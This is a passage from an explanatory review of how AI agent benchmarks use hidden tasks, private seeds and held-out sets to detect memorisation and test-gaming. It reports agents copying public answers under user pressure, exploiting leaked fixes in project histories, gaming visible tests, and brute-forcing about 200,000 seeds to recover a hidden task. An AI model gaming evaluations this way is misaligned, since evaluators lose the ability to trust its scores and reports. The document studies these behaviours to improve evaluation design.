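| Insistent (used in the main experiment) | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Hostile, with swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

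More insistent users seem to have made exploitation happen earlier. The lower figure for hostile users could easily be due to chance, since it differs from the figure for the insistent setting by only four runs.

Instructions about the answers had a much larger effect. With the standard prompt, the agents exploited the answers in all 12 runs. Describing the public data as a held-out test set, to be used only for evaluation, reduced this to nine. Banning the use of the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. The fall from 12 runs to one is much too large to be chance, although three tasks are not many to generalize from. The fall also suggests that the agents were not determined to cheat. On the Russian task, Sonnet 4.6 first proposed copying the answers, then noticed the ban and went back to ordinary methods. Its public and hidden scores were both 0.97.

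### Whether more capable agents game more

Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited the public answers more often. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Between the agents' capability and their exploitation rates, it was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps. These results sound contradictory, but the studies measured different things:

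| | SpecBench | AgentPressureBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent could see | Tests of single features | The answers to the public data |
| Outcome | Average size of the gap | Share of runs with exploitation |
| Measure of capability | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Rank on the hidden scores for the same tasks |
| More capable agents | Had smaller gaps | Exploited more often |

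On SpecBench, all the models had nearly the same visible score, so the gap between visible and hidden scores depended almost entirely on the hidden score. A model that writes better programs passes more hidden tests and so has a smaller gap, whether or not any model is gaming the tests. On AgentPressureBench, an agent could cheat by copying a column, which takes one line of code. The exploitation rate counts how often agents did something like this, regardless of how much it changed their scores. An agent can exploit answers often and still have a small gap if its honest work is good.

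An earlier study of GPU programs, which Zhao and colleagues append to their paper, measured how often agents improved the public score without improving the private one, and how large the gap between the scores was. The public score was the speed of one isolated operation, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Claude Opus 4.5 improved only the public score most often (84.0% of the time) but had the smallest average gap. GPT-5.1-Codex did so least often (70.5%) and had the largest. The gap estimates are imprecise, so the ranking by gap size is uncertain. Some of these cases may also not involve gaming the test, because speeding up one operation does little for a program that spends most of its time on other work.

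The link between capability and exploitation on AgentPressureBench may also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. The GPT and Claude families had similar average ranks on the hidden scores (0.62 and 0.58, where 1 is best), but the GPT models exploited the answers more than twice as often. The four older models, DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models, account for only about 15 of the 403 exploitative runs and appear to have ranked much lower. A correlation across 13 agents may mostly reflect the difference between these four and the rest.

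Other studies disagree about whether newer models reward hack more. Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking became less common as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, and they saw no significant trend over time across all developers. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks than the ones they tested. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, compared scores from a standard harness with those from a stricter one. It reports that reward hacking was far more common in newer models, though GPT models did not show the same increase. Better models are probably more able to find a shortcut but less likely to need one, so hacking could become more or less common depending on how hard the tasks are and how easy the shortcut is.

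### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 public tasks and 58 of 100 hidden ones. The gap is 12 points, but another 100 tasks of each kind would have given a different figure. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. Here this gives √(0.21/100 + 0.2436/100), or about 6.7 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1 to 25 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap at all, and also with a gap twice as large as the one observed. With 500 tasks in each set, the same rates give an interval of about 6 to 18 points. It takes about 120 tasks in each set before the interval around a 12-point gap excludes zero.

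Many test sets are smaller than that. One AgentPressureBench task, predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, has 45 public passengers and 45 hidden ones. If an honest model had a true accuracy of 80% on this task, its public and hidden scores would often differ by 10 points, and by more than 17 about one time in 20. The pilot's result is much clearer because it used 200 hidden records. Sampling error on its hidden accuracy of 81% is only about 5 points either way, so chance cannot explain the 19-point gap.

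The formula also assumes that task results are independent, and results on related tasks are not. If ten bugs come from the same software project, an agent that cannot install the project fails all ten. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 100 tasks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 100 tasks then give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval around the 12-point gap widens to about −10 to 34. Running the same tasks again doesn't solve this, because it shows how consistent an agent is on those tasks but adds no new ones.

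SpecBench has 4,562 tests, but all the tests for a task run on the same program, so a single design fault, such as the missing record of column names, can make many hidden tests fail together. The results can therefore be less precise than those from 4,562 independent tests. It is safer to calculate one gap for each of the 30 tasks and measure how much the gaps vary. If their standard deviation were 30 points, for example, the 95% interval for the average gap would extend about 11 points either way.

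More tasks reduce sampling error, but they do not correct for a harder hidden set. An agent that has never seen any of the tasks might complete 85% of easy ones and 40% of hard ones. If two thirds of the public tasks are easy, it would score 70% on them. If only 40% of the hidden tasks are easy, it would score 58% there. This is the same 12-point gap as before, with no gaming or memorisation. With thousands of tasks, the interval would be narrow and exclude zero, but we still could not tell from it whether the agent was familiar with the public set. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder by design, and SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks, which come from company code, may be harder too.

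One way to allow for difficulty is to run a second agent that cannot have been exposed to the public tasks and subtract its gap from the first agent's. If the second agent scores 60% on the public set and 50% on the hidden set, difficulty probably accounts for 10 of the first agent's 12 points, leaving 2 to explain. This assumes that the harder tasks affect both agents about equally. The result is also less precise than a single gap, because it includes the sampling errors of both. Even with 500 tasks in each set, the remaining 2 points would be uncertain by about 8.5 points either way if the two agents' results were independent. The real uncertainty could be smaller because both agents attempt the same tasks.

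## Choosing what to hold out

A good score on hidden tasks shows that an agent can do other tasks of the same kind. If the hidden tasks are all SymPy bugs, an agent that repairs 80% of them may still do badly on other Python libraries, and the score doesn't show whether it can book a flight. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose that the broader the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out material should differ from what agent developers can see.

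### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which needs different held-out material. They also checked how many of 17 agent benchmarks met the rule in mid-2024:

| What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Example of held-out material | Benchmarks that met the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task under fixed conditions ("distribution-specific") | More samples of the same sort | New school maths problems like the public ones | 1 of 1 |
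| One task under changing conditions ("task-specific") | Samples from changed conditions | Flight bookings on a site with a new layout | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain ("domain-general") | Whole tasks | Jobs on websites that developers have never seen | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain ("general-purpose") | Whole domains | Robot control, for an agent developed on websites | 0 of 2 |

Machine learning researchers have usually needed only the first two rows, because a model such as a spam filter does only one task. But an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language will get tasks that nobody listed in advance.

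Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the rule. The survey counted a suitable held-out set even if the benchmark's builders had only announced it. Seven benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The other five had or planned one that was too similar to the public material. The count involves some guesswork because many benchmark papers did not make clear how general an ability they were measuring. These figures describe the field in 2024, and many agent benchmarks have appeared since.

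What to hold out from WebArena, the set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, depends on the ability it is meant to measure. To measure how well agents use those six sites, its builders should hold out altered versions of them, since real websites change, and keep the alterations secret so that developers can't tune their agents to them. To measure web use in general, they need sites that developers have never seen. WebArena held out neither kind of site, so STeP's score of 35.8% is little evidence of how well it would do beyond those 812 tasks.

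Kapoor and colleagues also suggest testing the leading agents on the real task, such as shopping on Amazon as well as on a copy of a shop, though they accept that this is not always practical. They hold benchmark builders responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing them off in one benchmark is much easier than checking every agent for them.

### New codebases for the same task

SWE-Bench Pro holds out whole codebases. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, its 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source projects, and its 276 private tasks from 18 codebases belonging to start-ups. In all three sets, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature so that the tests pass. A high score on the hidden sets would therefore suggest that an agent can do this kind of work in different codebases, but it would not show that the agent can review code or design a system.

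The sets also differ in how well they keep solutions out of training data. The open-source projects use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* presents these licences as a legal deterrent to training AI on the code. But the code is still on the web, and the project histories include the human fixes even for the 858 held-out tasks, although the tasks themselves are secret. Only the start-ups' code is off the public internet.

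In 2025, Scale Labs found that scores were lower on the private code. GPT-5 resolved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph, a company that sells coding models and tools, copied more recent private scores from Scale's leaderboard on 14 September 2026 for its own page about *SWE-Bench Pro*. Four models have scores on both sets with the same harness, mini-swe-agent:

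| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7 |

The last column combines the published 95% intervals for the two scores. Three of the gaps are too large to be explained by chance if the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same codebase are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

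Contamination could explain part of these gaps, but harder projects or faulty tests in the private set could also lower the private scores. On the public set, Scale found that every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while some models resolved more than half in others. Agents also tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and outsiders can't check whether the private ones are better.

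Harder code should lower every model's score, but GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 4.8, which moved Claude from last of the four models to second. GPT-5.4 may have been more familiar with the public projects, or it may be weaker at the kind of code that start-ups write. Chance could also account for much of the difference between the two drops, which is about 11 points, with a margin of about 10 either way. This is also the largest of the six differences between pairs of models, and the largest of several differences is more likely to be inflated by chance.

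Older scores are even harder to compare. Morph's table pairs GPT-5's private score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%, an apparent gap of 27 points. But Scale published the same private score in 2025 next to a public score of 23.1%. According to Scale's public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, some runs stopped after 50 turns and others could continue for 250. So about 19 of the 27 points probably come from a change in how Scale ran the public test.

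Answers left in the environment may also have raised some scores. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report about mini-swe-agent, the harness used for all four pairs of scores. The public tasks came with each project's full history, including the human fix, and Claude Opus 4.6 had used it on 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said whether its scores come from the corrected version. If the private environments also include project histories, an agent could find the fixes there too.

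The 858 held-out tasks would allow a fairer comparison, but Scale does not publish scores for them on its leaderboards.

### Private puzzles in a familiar format

The ARC-AGI tests use new tasks for every private set, but this protected the tests less than their creators had hoped. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to public puzzles does not solve the private ones. A harder version from 2025, ARC-AGI-2, kept the same format.

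The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer can get around this without seeing a private puzzle:

1. Have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions by program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat this for millions of puzzles.

After enough rounds, most private puzzles will closely resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

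Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses green for 3 and magenta for 6, so the model had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training. This is good evidence that the model recognised the format, but much weaker evidence that it had practised on vast numbers of similar puzzles, because it could have learned the colour code from public ARC material. It also doesn't show how many points this familiarity added.

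### Making the private tasks different

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. There are three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models through their online services |
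| Fully private | 55 | Scoring entries to the ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private set carries a small risk of leaks, because testing a company's model means sending the games to that company's servers. The foundation gives the fully private set to very few partners.

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, and developers could train on the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 instead keeps most of its games private, with more than four for every public one, and the public games are only a demonstration. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also keeps most of its task suite private and publishes a small sample.

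The private games are also harder than the public ones and use a wider range of rules, few of which appear in the public set. The foundation wants the two sets to differ because it aims to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, whereas most benchmark builders want hidden tasks that match the public ones.

As a practical test, the foundation considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each take a 200-line program are too similar if one 200-line program can solve both.

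Official scores never come from the public games. To show how little a score on them would mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. For official runs, it gives every model the same short instructions and no harness of its own.

That decision followed an experiment with harnesses built around public games. The foundation hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how few moves an agent needs compared with people, and the results varied widely from game to game. On a variant of a game labelled TR87, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

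The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on known games does not carry over to unknown ones, but these two results support a milder conclusion, that it carries over to some and not others. Neither game is among the three the foundation names as the researchers' targets, and the harness seems to have helped enormously on one and not at all on the other. An average over the public set would have hidden this difference. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could handle the game's screen and controls, so its 0% without a harness must have had some other cause.

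Because the private tasks are so different from the public ones, the foundation can't use the gap between public and private scores to find out whether a developer trained on the public games. It can still use the private score to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar games. To detect memorisation, an evaluator needs hidden tasks that closely match the public ones. An evaluator who also wants to test for broad ability needs a second hidden set, made up of tasks unlike the public ones.

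### Shortcuts shared by every task

All 135 ARC-AGI-3 games have the same kind of screen and a small set of controls. Tasks in other benchmarks often share file layouts, document styles or the format in which tools return results. An agent can come to depend on these shared features, and new tasks from the same benchmark will not reveal this dependence because they have the same features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it a benchmark-wide shortcut in *Bad Genius*.

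A coding agent can improve a harness automatically. It runs the benchmark, reads the scores and transcripts, and rewrites the harness's instructions, memory and rules for using tools. It repeats this several times, while the model inside the harness stays the same. Held-out tasks would expose a rule such as "for this question, open that document", since it is useless for any other question.

OfficeQA is a set of 246 questions about US Treasury documents. More than half of the questions mention a unit, such as millions of dollars, and in 95.2% of cases where a document states a unit, a table begins on the next line. An instruction in the harness to look for units just above a table will therefore work on nearly every OfficeQA question, including unseen ones, but may fail on documents with a different layout. An instruction to keep track of every number's unit is sound advice anywhere, because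 the model can't answer the questions correctly otherwise.

To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues change how a benchmark presents its tasks and keep the questions, answers and scoring the same. They might move notes to a different place or reorder the fields in a tool's output. The change could make the tasks harder for any harness, so they compare the improved harness with the original one both times:

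L = (R_new − R_old) − (R′_new − R′_old)

R_new and R_old are the scores of the improved and original harnesses on the benchmark as released, and R′_new and R′_old are their scores after the change. L is the part of the improvement that disappears. If the improved harness leads by 10 points on the released benchmark and by 3 after the change, L is 7.

Their own method for improving harnesses, CHASE, uses this test during development. A second agent looks for changes that make the improvement disappear, and a program checks that each change leaves the tasks intact. If the loss shows up again on fresh tasks, every later version of the harness has to keep its improvement under that change as well. Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an existing method that checks its rewrites on held-out tasks. These are the improvements over the original harness, in percentage points, on tasks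 that neither method had used:

| Benchmark | Method | As released | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn-Ledger (208 tasks) | HarnessEvolve | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| | CHASE | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| OfficeQA (76 questions) | HarnessEvolve | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| | CHASE | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (21 tasks) | HarnessEvolve | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| | CHASE | 11.4 | 10.5 |

The clearest result comes from Syn-Ledger, an artificial set of bookkeeping tasks in which the researchers planted shortcuts that they could later remove. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on unseen tasks, but only 3.0 points without the shortcuts, a gain that could be due to chance. An ordinary held-out set would have missed this. Removing the shortcuts also cut the original harness's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the model was relying on them before any tuning. However, the size of these drops depends on how the researchers built the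 tasks, and the shortcuts in real benchmarks may be much weaker.

The evidence from real benchmarks is thin. During development on 49 OfficeQA questions, one version of the CHASE harness led the original by 8.2 points, then trailed it by 5.1 when search results came back in a different format. In the final test, neither method's improvement shrank. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a validated selection of public tasks that Scale released in September 2026, HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its improvement, but this was a loss of only five successes out of 105 attempts (five at each of 21 tasks).

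The comparison also favours CHASE, because Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on changes that CHASE had found and then trained its own harness to withstand, but that HarnessEvolve had not been exposed to. Those changes came from attacks on CHASE's harness, so they may also have missed any shortcuts HarnessEvolve used.

### Whole benchmarks as held-out tests

An evaluator can avoid guessing which features matter by testing the agent on a benchmark that played no part in its development. The tasks, documents, tools and scoring may all differ at once. Zhu and colleagues did a modest version of this with OfficeQA Pro V2, which has 90 questions about a separate collection of documents. HarnessEvolve had the highest score on the final OfficeQA questions, but on the new collection it scored 24.1%, below the original harness's 27.0%. CHASE scored 30.4%. The difference between CHASE and HarnessEvolve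 is larger than chance would easily explain, and CHASE had no special preparation for this test.

This kind of test is even more important for agents that rewrite their own code, because they can adapt to a benchmark over many rounds without a person noticing. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that repeatedly rewrites the harness of an AI research agent. The agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a prediction model, within a fixed budget. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites. It kept a rewrite only if the new version did better than the previous best on a fixed set of tasks.

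The agent saw public scores while it worked, and the system chose between versions using private scores that the agent never saw. The average private score of the best version rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people at the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. This rise alone is weak evidence of a better agent, because picking the best of 100 versions favours ones that were lucky or happen to suit those tasks, even when the data behind the scores is private.

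The researchers therefore tested the starting version, two improved versions and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had not influenced the choice:

- ALE-Bench: 10 optimisation problems from programming contests
- MLE-Bench: 22 machine learning competitions from Kaggle
- FML-Bench: 18 problems set in machine learning research code
- WeatherBench 2: one task, improving a physics-based weather model

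Both improved versions beat the starting version on all four held-out benchmarks, and the final one matched or beat the human-built agent on each, so the gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection. But the final version was best on only two of the benchmarks. On MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, a version from about halfway through the run did better despite its lower selection score, so some of the later progress on the selection tasks did not carry over.

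Under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, the first three benchmarks hold out tasks from kinds of work already used in the selection, and only WeatherBench 2 holds out a domain. It contributes a single task, with three runs per agent. The improved versions made nearly the same successful changes to the weather model in every run, while the starting version and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This is encouraging, but one task cannot show that the agent would do well in unfamiliar domains generally. The tested versions also all came from one run of AIDE², which accepted seven rewrites. Two other full runs accepted only two and four.

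These four benchmarks are public, so the model inside the agent may have seen some of their tasks in training. That would inflate the scores, but it should inflate them about equally for the old and new versions of the agent, so it is less of a problem for measuring improvement than for measuring ability.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for a side effect on a fifth set of unfamiliar tasks, using the design of the GPU study that Zhao and colleagues appended to their SpecBench paper. The starting version of the agent improved only the speed of the isolated operation in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final version did so in 12 (32%). The human-built agent did so in 15, too close to 12 to show a difference between it and the final version. The researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall. One possibility is a line AIDE² added to the agent's instructions, reminding the model that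 its solutions would be scored on private data it could not see.

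## Generating test cases from private seeds

Hidden tasks take a lot of work to write, and a single leak can make them useless. An evaluator with a task generator can replace them by running the program again with a new private seed. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Publish the generator so that anyone can inspect how it builds instances.
2. Draw a seed at random and keep it secret.
3. Run the generator with that seed to create an instance.
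4. Solve the instance with a reference solver, a program that already contains a correct method for this kind of task.
5. Check the solver's answer with the validator that will later score the agents.
6. If the solver fails or the validator rejects its answer, discard the instance and draw another by a fixed rule, so that one seed still determines the whole test.
7. Give the accepted instances to the agent and score its answers.
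8. Retire the seed once outsiders could have learned the instances, and draw a new one for the next round.

Steps 4 to 6 are there because random numbers can produce an impossible task. A program that generates electricity networks might create a town that needs more power than its power stations can supply. Every agent would fail that instance, no matter how capable it was.

### Redrawn cases in power engineering

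*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) follows this procedure closely. The benchmark has 41 families of tasks from eight areas of electric power engineering. In one family, the agent calculates the current in a short circuit. In another, it schedules the generators and batteries of a small local grid as cheaply as possible. The agent reads the network's data from one file and writes its answer to another, and the validator recalculates the physics. An answer that breaks a hard constraint, such as a generator's limit, scores 0. Other answers score up to 1, depending on how close they come to the reference solver's answer.

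Each family has one public case, and the generator makes held-out cases by redrawing its numbers. Some of these numbers have to change together. For example, if a fault moves to another section of the network, the fault indicator readings and customer complaints have to match the new location. The generator keeps a case only if the reference solver solves it, the validator accepts the solver's answer, and no small change to that answer scores higher. Without the last condition, a mediocre answer could earn full marks if the solver's own answer were mediocre.

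To test the generator, Trashchenkov drew eight cases from each family, 328 in all. The generator found an acceptable case every time within its limit on redraws. The reference solver solved all 328, but this adds little, because the generator had already discarded any case the solver couldn't solve. The solver and the validator can also share a mistake. This happened in one family, and the mistake was discovered only because three agents all "failed" the same case.

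All eight cases were different in 40 of the 41 families. In the remaining family, the agent has to locate a faulty section of the network, and there are only a few sections to choose from, so the eight draws gave four distinct cases. In the other families, the redrawn quantities typically varied by about 20% of their average. A load of 100 kilowatts in one case might be 80 or 120 in the next, and an engineer would treat both the same way.

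In June 2026, Trashchenkov gave three agents the public case and one new held-out case from every family. "Feasible" answers meet every hard constraint, and "perfect" ones score exactly 1:

| Agent | Public feasible | Public perfect | Public mean | Held-out feasible | Held-out perfect | Held-out mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 40/41 | 38/41 | 0.973 | 41/41 | 40/41 | 0.995 |
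| Cursor (Composer 2.5) | 40/41 | 39/41 | 0.973 | 41/41 | 41/41 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Flash, free version) | 39/41 | 39/41 | 0.951 | 40/41 | 39/41 | 0.973 |

Every agent scored 2 to 3 points higher on the held-out cases than on the public ones. One failed case lowers a score by 2.4 points, so the difference is about one case per agent. There is no sign that the agents relied on remembered answers to the public cases.

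This is reassuring but not surprising. The benchmark was new, so the models had probably not trained on its public cases, and Trashchenkov expects the generator to become useful later, as models train on them. Agents that can solve nearly every case also have little need for remembered answers. Weaker models would be a better test. Trashchenkov ran four of them, but only on the public cases, where their mean scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 depending on the model and harness.

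The sample is also small, with one attempt at one held-out case per family. If the 41 results were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 93% would still get all 41 right about one time in 20.

### Seeds that anyone can work out

Some benchmarks use seeds to make results repeatable rather than to keep the test secret. Agentick's documentation page *Experiments* describes a benchmark of 38 tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. For every task and difficulty level, the software derives 25 evaluation seeds and 2,000 training seeds using SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, so everyone who runs Agentick gets the same 25 mazes at each difficulty level, and laboratories can compare scores directly.

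They can also look up the mazes in advance. The documented function `get_eval_seeds` returns the 25 seeds for any task, so nobody needs to reverse SHA-256, which is extremely hard. The documentation tells users never to train on the evaluation seeds, but only their honesty prevents it.

An evaluator can have both repeatability and secrecy by adding a secret key to the function's input:

seed = H(key, task, difficulty, instance number)

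H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The evaluator can regenerate the same test at any time, but nobody without the key can.

Even a secret seed needs to be long, because an agent may be able to find a short one by trial and error. Shao and colleagues describe a constructed test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the numbers it had seen in the first round, and it then picked the best option in every round. Publishing the generator makes this attack easier, since anyone can run it and compare its output with the instance they were given. If the generator is fast, a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit seed, but a random 128-bit seed has far too many to search.

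### Hidden systems and admission tests

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes 27 task families that use secret keys. In each one, the agent runs experiments to discover something hidden, then commits to an answer. In the easiest version of a family called group testing, one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent can test any group of samples together to find out whether the contaminated one is among them, but it has only five tests, so it has to halve the possibilities each time. The instructions give the complete scoring rule, so an agent can't fail because of a condition it didn't know about.

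Training, development and final test instances have separate keys. A developer with the generator and the training key can make as many practice instances as they like, but Openhagen, which runs the benchmark, never gives out the final key. Unlike Trashchenkov, Lorup does not publish the generators. Research and industry partners can license them, and others can have their agents play the final instances of the 92 "core" levels through an online service that shows only the task and the result.

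The admission test applies to a whole difficulty level. Scripted programs play 64 development instances of the level, which has to meet three conditions:

| Program | What it does | Required success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Tracks every explanation that fits the evidence and picks the experiment that best separates them | At least 75% |
| Naive strategy | Does something plausible without reasoning from the results, such as testing in a fixed order | At most 25% |
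| Shortcuts | Follow a particular habit, such as submitting the correct answer to another instance | At most 35% each |

Trashchenkov's generator checks that each case has a solution. Lorup's test also checks that an agent can't often succeed without the intended reasoning, which private seeds alone don't ensure. All 178 levels in the suite passed. But as Lorup acknowledges, the test covers only strategies that somebody thought of and programmed. It also leaves out some of those. For example, in the harder levels of a family about tuning industrial controllers, a crude rule of thumb succeeds 44 to 72% of the time, which Lorup reports without applying the 35% limit to it.

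On 360 final instances from the core levels, the oracle succeeded 97.8% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 58.3%, and two smaller models 35.8% and 9.4%. DeepSeek ended 37% of its attempts without a valid action, mostly because it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, which included its reasoning. It solved 92.5% of the attempts it finished.

The other 86 levels are harder, and many link several problems about the same hidden system. In the longest ones, which have eight or more stages, old results disappear from view and the agent has to keep notes. Lorup compared several systems on 84 final instances from these levels:

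| System | Solved, out of 84 | Longest tasks solved, out of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per call | 32 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per call | 57 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no token limit set by the benchmark | 71 | 8 |
| Oracle | 79 | 13 |

The same model solved 25 more instances when it had a larger reasoning budget. Keeping instances secret does not correct for too small a budget. The longest tasks were still difficult for both models. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed on even longer development tasks, it had usually lost information it should have written down.

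The final key hid the instances from agent developers but not from the benchmark's developer, Lorup, who used DeepSeek's results on final instances to judge how hard the upper levels should be. After DeepSeek's first attempt, Lorup changed some of the wording and how the software reads malformed replies, then ran DeepSeek on the same instances again. The level settings came from development instances, but Lorup still expects that choosing levels that were hard for DeepSeek made its score on those levels too low and made other models look better by comparison.

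### How many levels an agent needs to see

Researchers were using seeds to separate training from testing before agents were built on language models. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Each seed produces a different level. The researchers trained eight agents by trial and error on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played levels it had never seen.

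Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and those trained on 16,000 still showed a noticeable gap. The ninth agent, which met about 2 million levels in training, did best on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues note that earlier studies had used far fewer training levels than this. OpenAI's later Procgen benchmark extended the approach to a collection of games.

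An evaluator with a private seed is most likely to see a large gap between public and private scores when developers have tuned their agent on only a few public instances. If developers have the generator, they can practise on millions of instances, and the gap may disappear even if the generator covers less than the evaluator wanted to test. In CoinRun, for example, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. An agent that ran right and avoided obstacles would succeed on unseen levels without having learned to look for the coin, and the evaluator could not detect this by changing the seed.

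### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A new seed changes the numbers in a task but usually not the method for solving it. The Power Systems Agent Benchmark includes its reference solvers in its public code, so a developer could copy all 41 into a harness and get nearly full marks with any seed. The agent would just have to recognise which task family each case came from. Only testing on held-out task families would reveal this kind of preparation.

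In one of Lorup's training experiments, a small model improved on fresh instances of the problem family it was trained on, but not on a second family. Both families consist of laboratory problems outside the main suite. In the first, the agent designs a replication to check whether an experimental result holds up. In the second, it decides whether two measuring methods are interchangeable. After training on 384 replication problems, the model's success rate on new replication problems rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. Its success rate on the measuring problems showed no real change, going from 14.1% to 12.5%. Testing only on fresh seeds from the first family would have suggested that the model had become much better at laboratory work in general.

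Training on generated tasks can also teach an agent bad habits. Lorup trained the same small model on most of the main suite, which raised its success on new instances of 12 trained families from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it made fewer formatting errors. In one family, the agent is supposed to answer questions about cause and effect by intervening in a system and observing what changes. On one type of question, the model skipped the intervention and estimated the answer from existing data in 5 of 23 attempts before training and 19 of 24 after. Its overall success in that family hardly changed. Such estimates are close enough to count as correct in only 7 to 16% of instances, too few for the admission test to reject the level.

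Some generators can't produce many different instances. A group-testing problem with one contaminated sample among 32 has only 32 possible answers, so a secret key will often produce a problem that an agent has already practised. When Lorup removed final instances whose hidden system had also appeared in training, group testing lost 26 of its 72 instances.

### Easy and hard draws

Instances from the same generator can differ greatly in difficulty. A perfect player needs about 50 steps to finish some CoinRun levels and 500 for others. On the power benchmark, all three agents broke a constraint in the public case of a family about scheduling electric-car batteries during a power cut. Trashchenkov calls this a genuine gap in ability. But Codex and Cursor met every constraint in the held-out cases, including the one from this family. One held-out case per family is too few to tell whether that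 case was easier or the agents' success varies from one attempt to the next.

Comparing agents on the same instances removes much of this problem. DeepSeek's two settings scored 30 percentage points apart on Lorup's 84 harder instances, with a 95% interval of 19 to 40. If each setting had run on its own draw of 84, the interval would have been about 15 to 44, because one draw might have been easier. The problem returns when the evaluator replaces a seed, since a higher score in the next round could come from a better agent or an easier test. Running an older agent on the new instances would help separate the two.

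### Reused seeds

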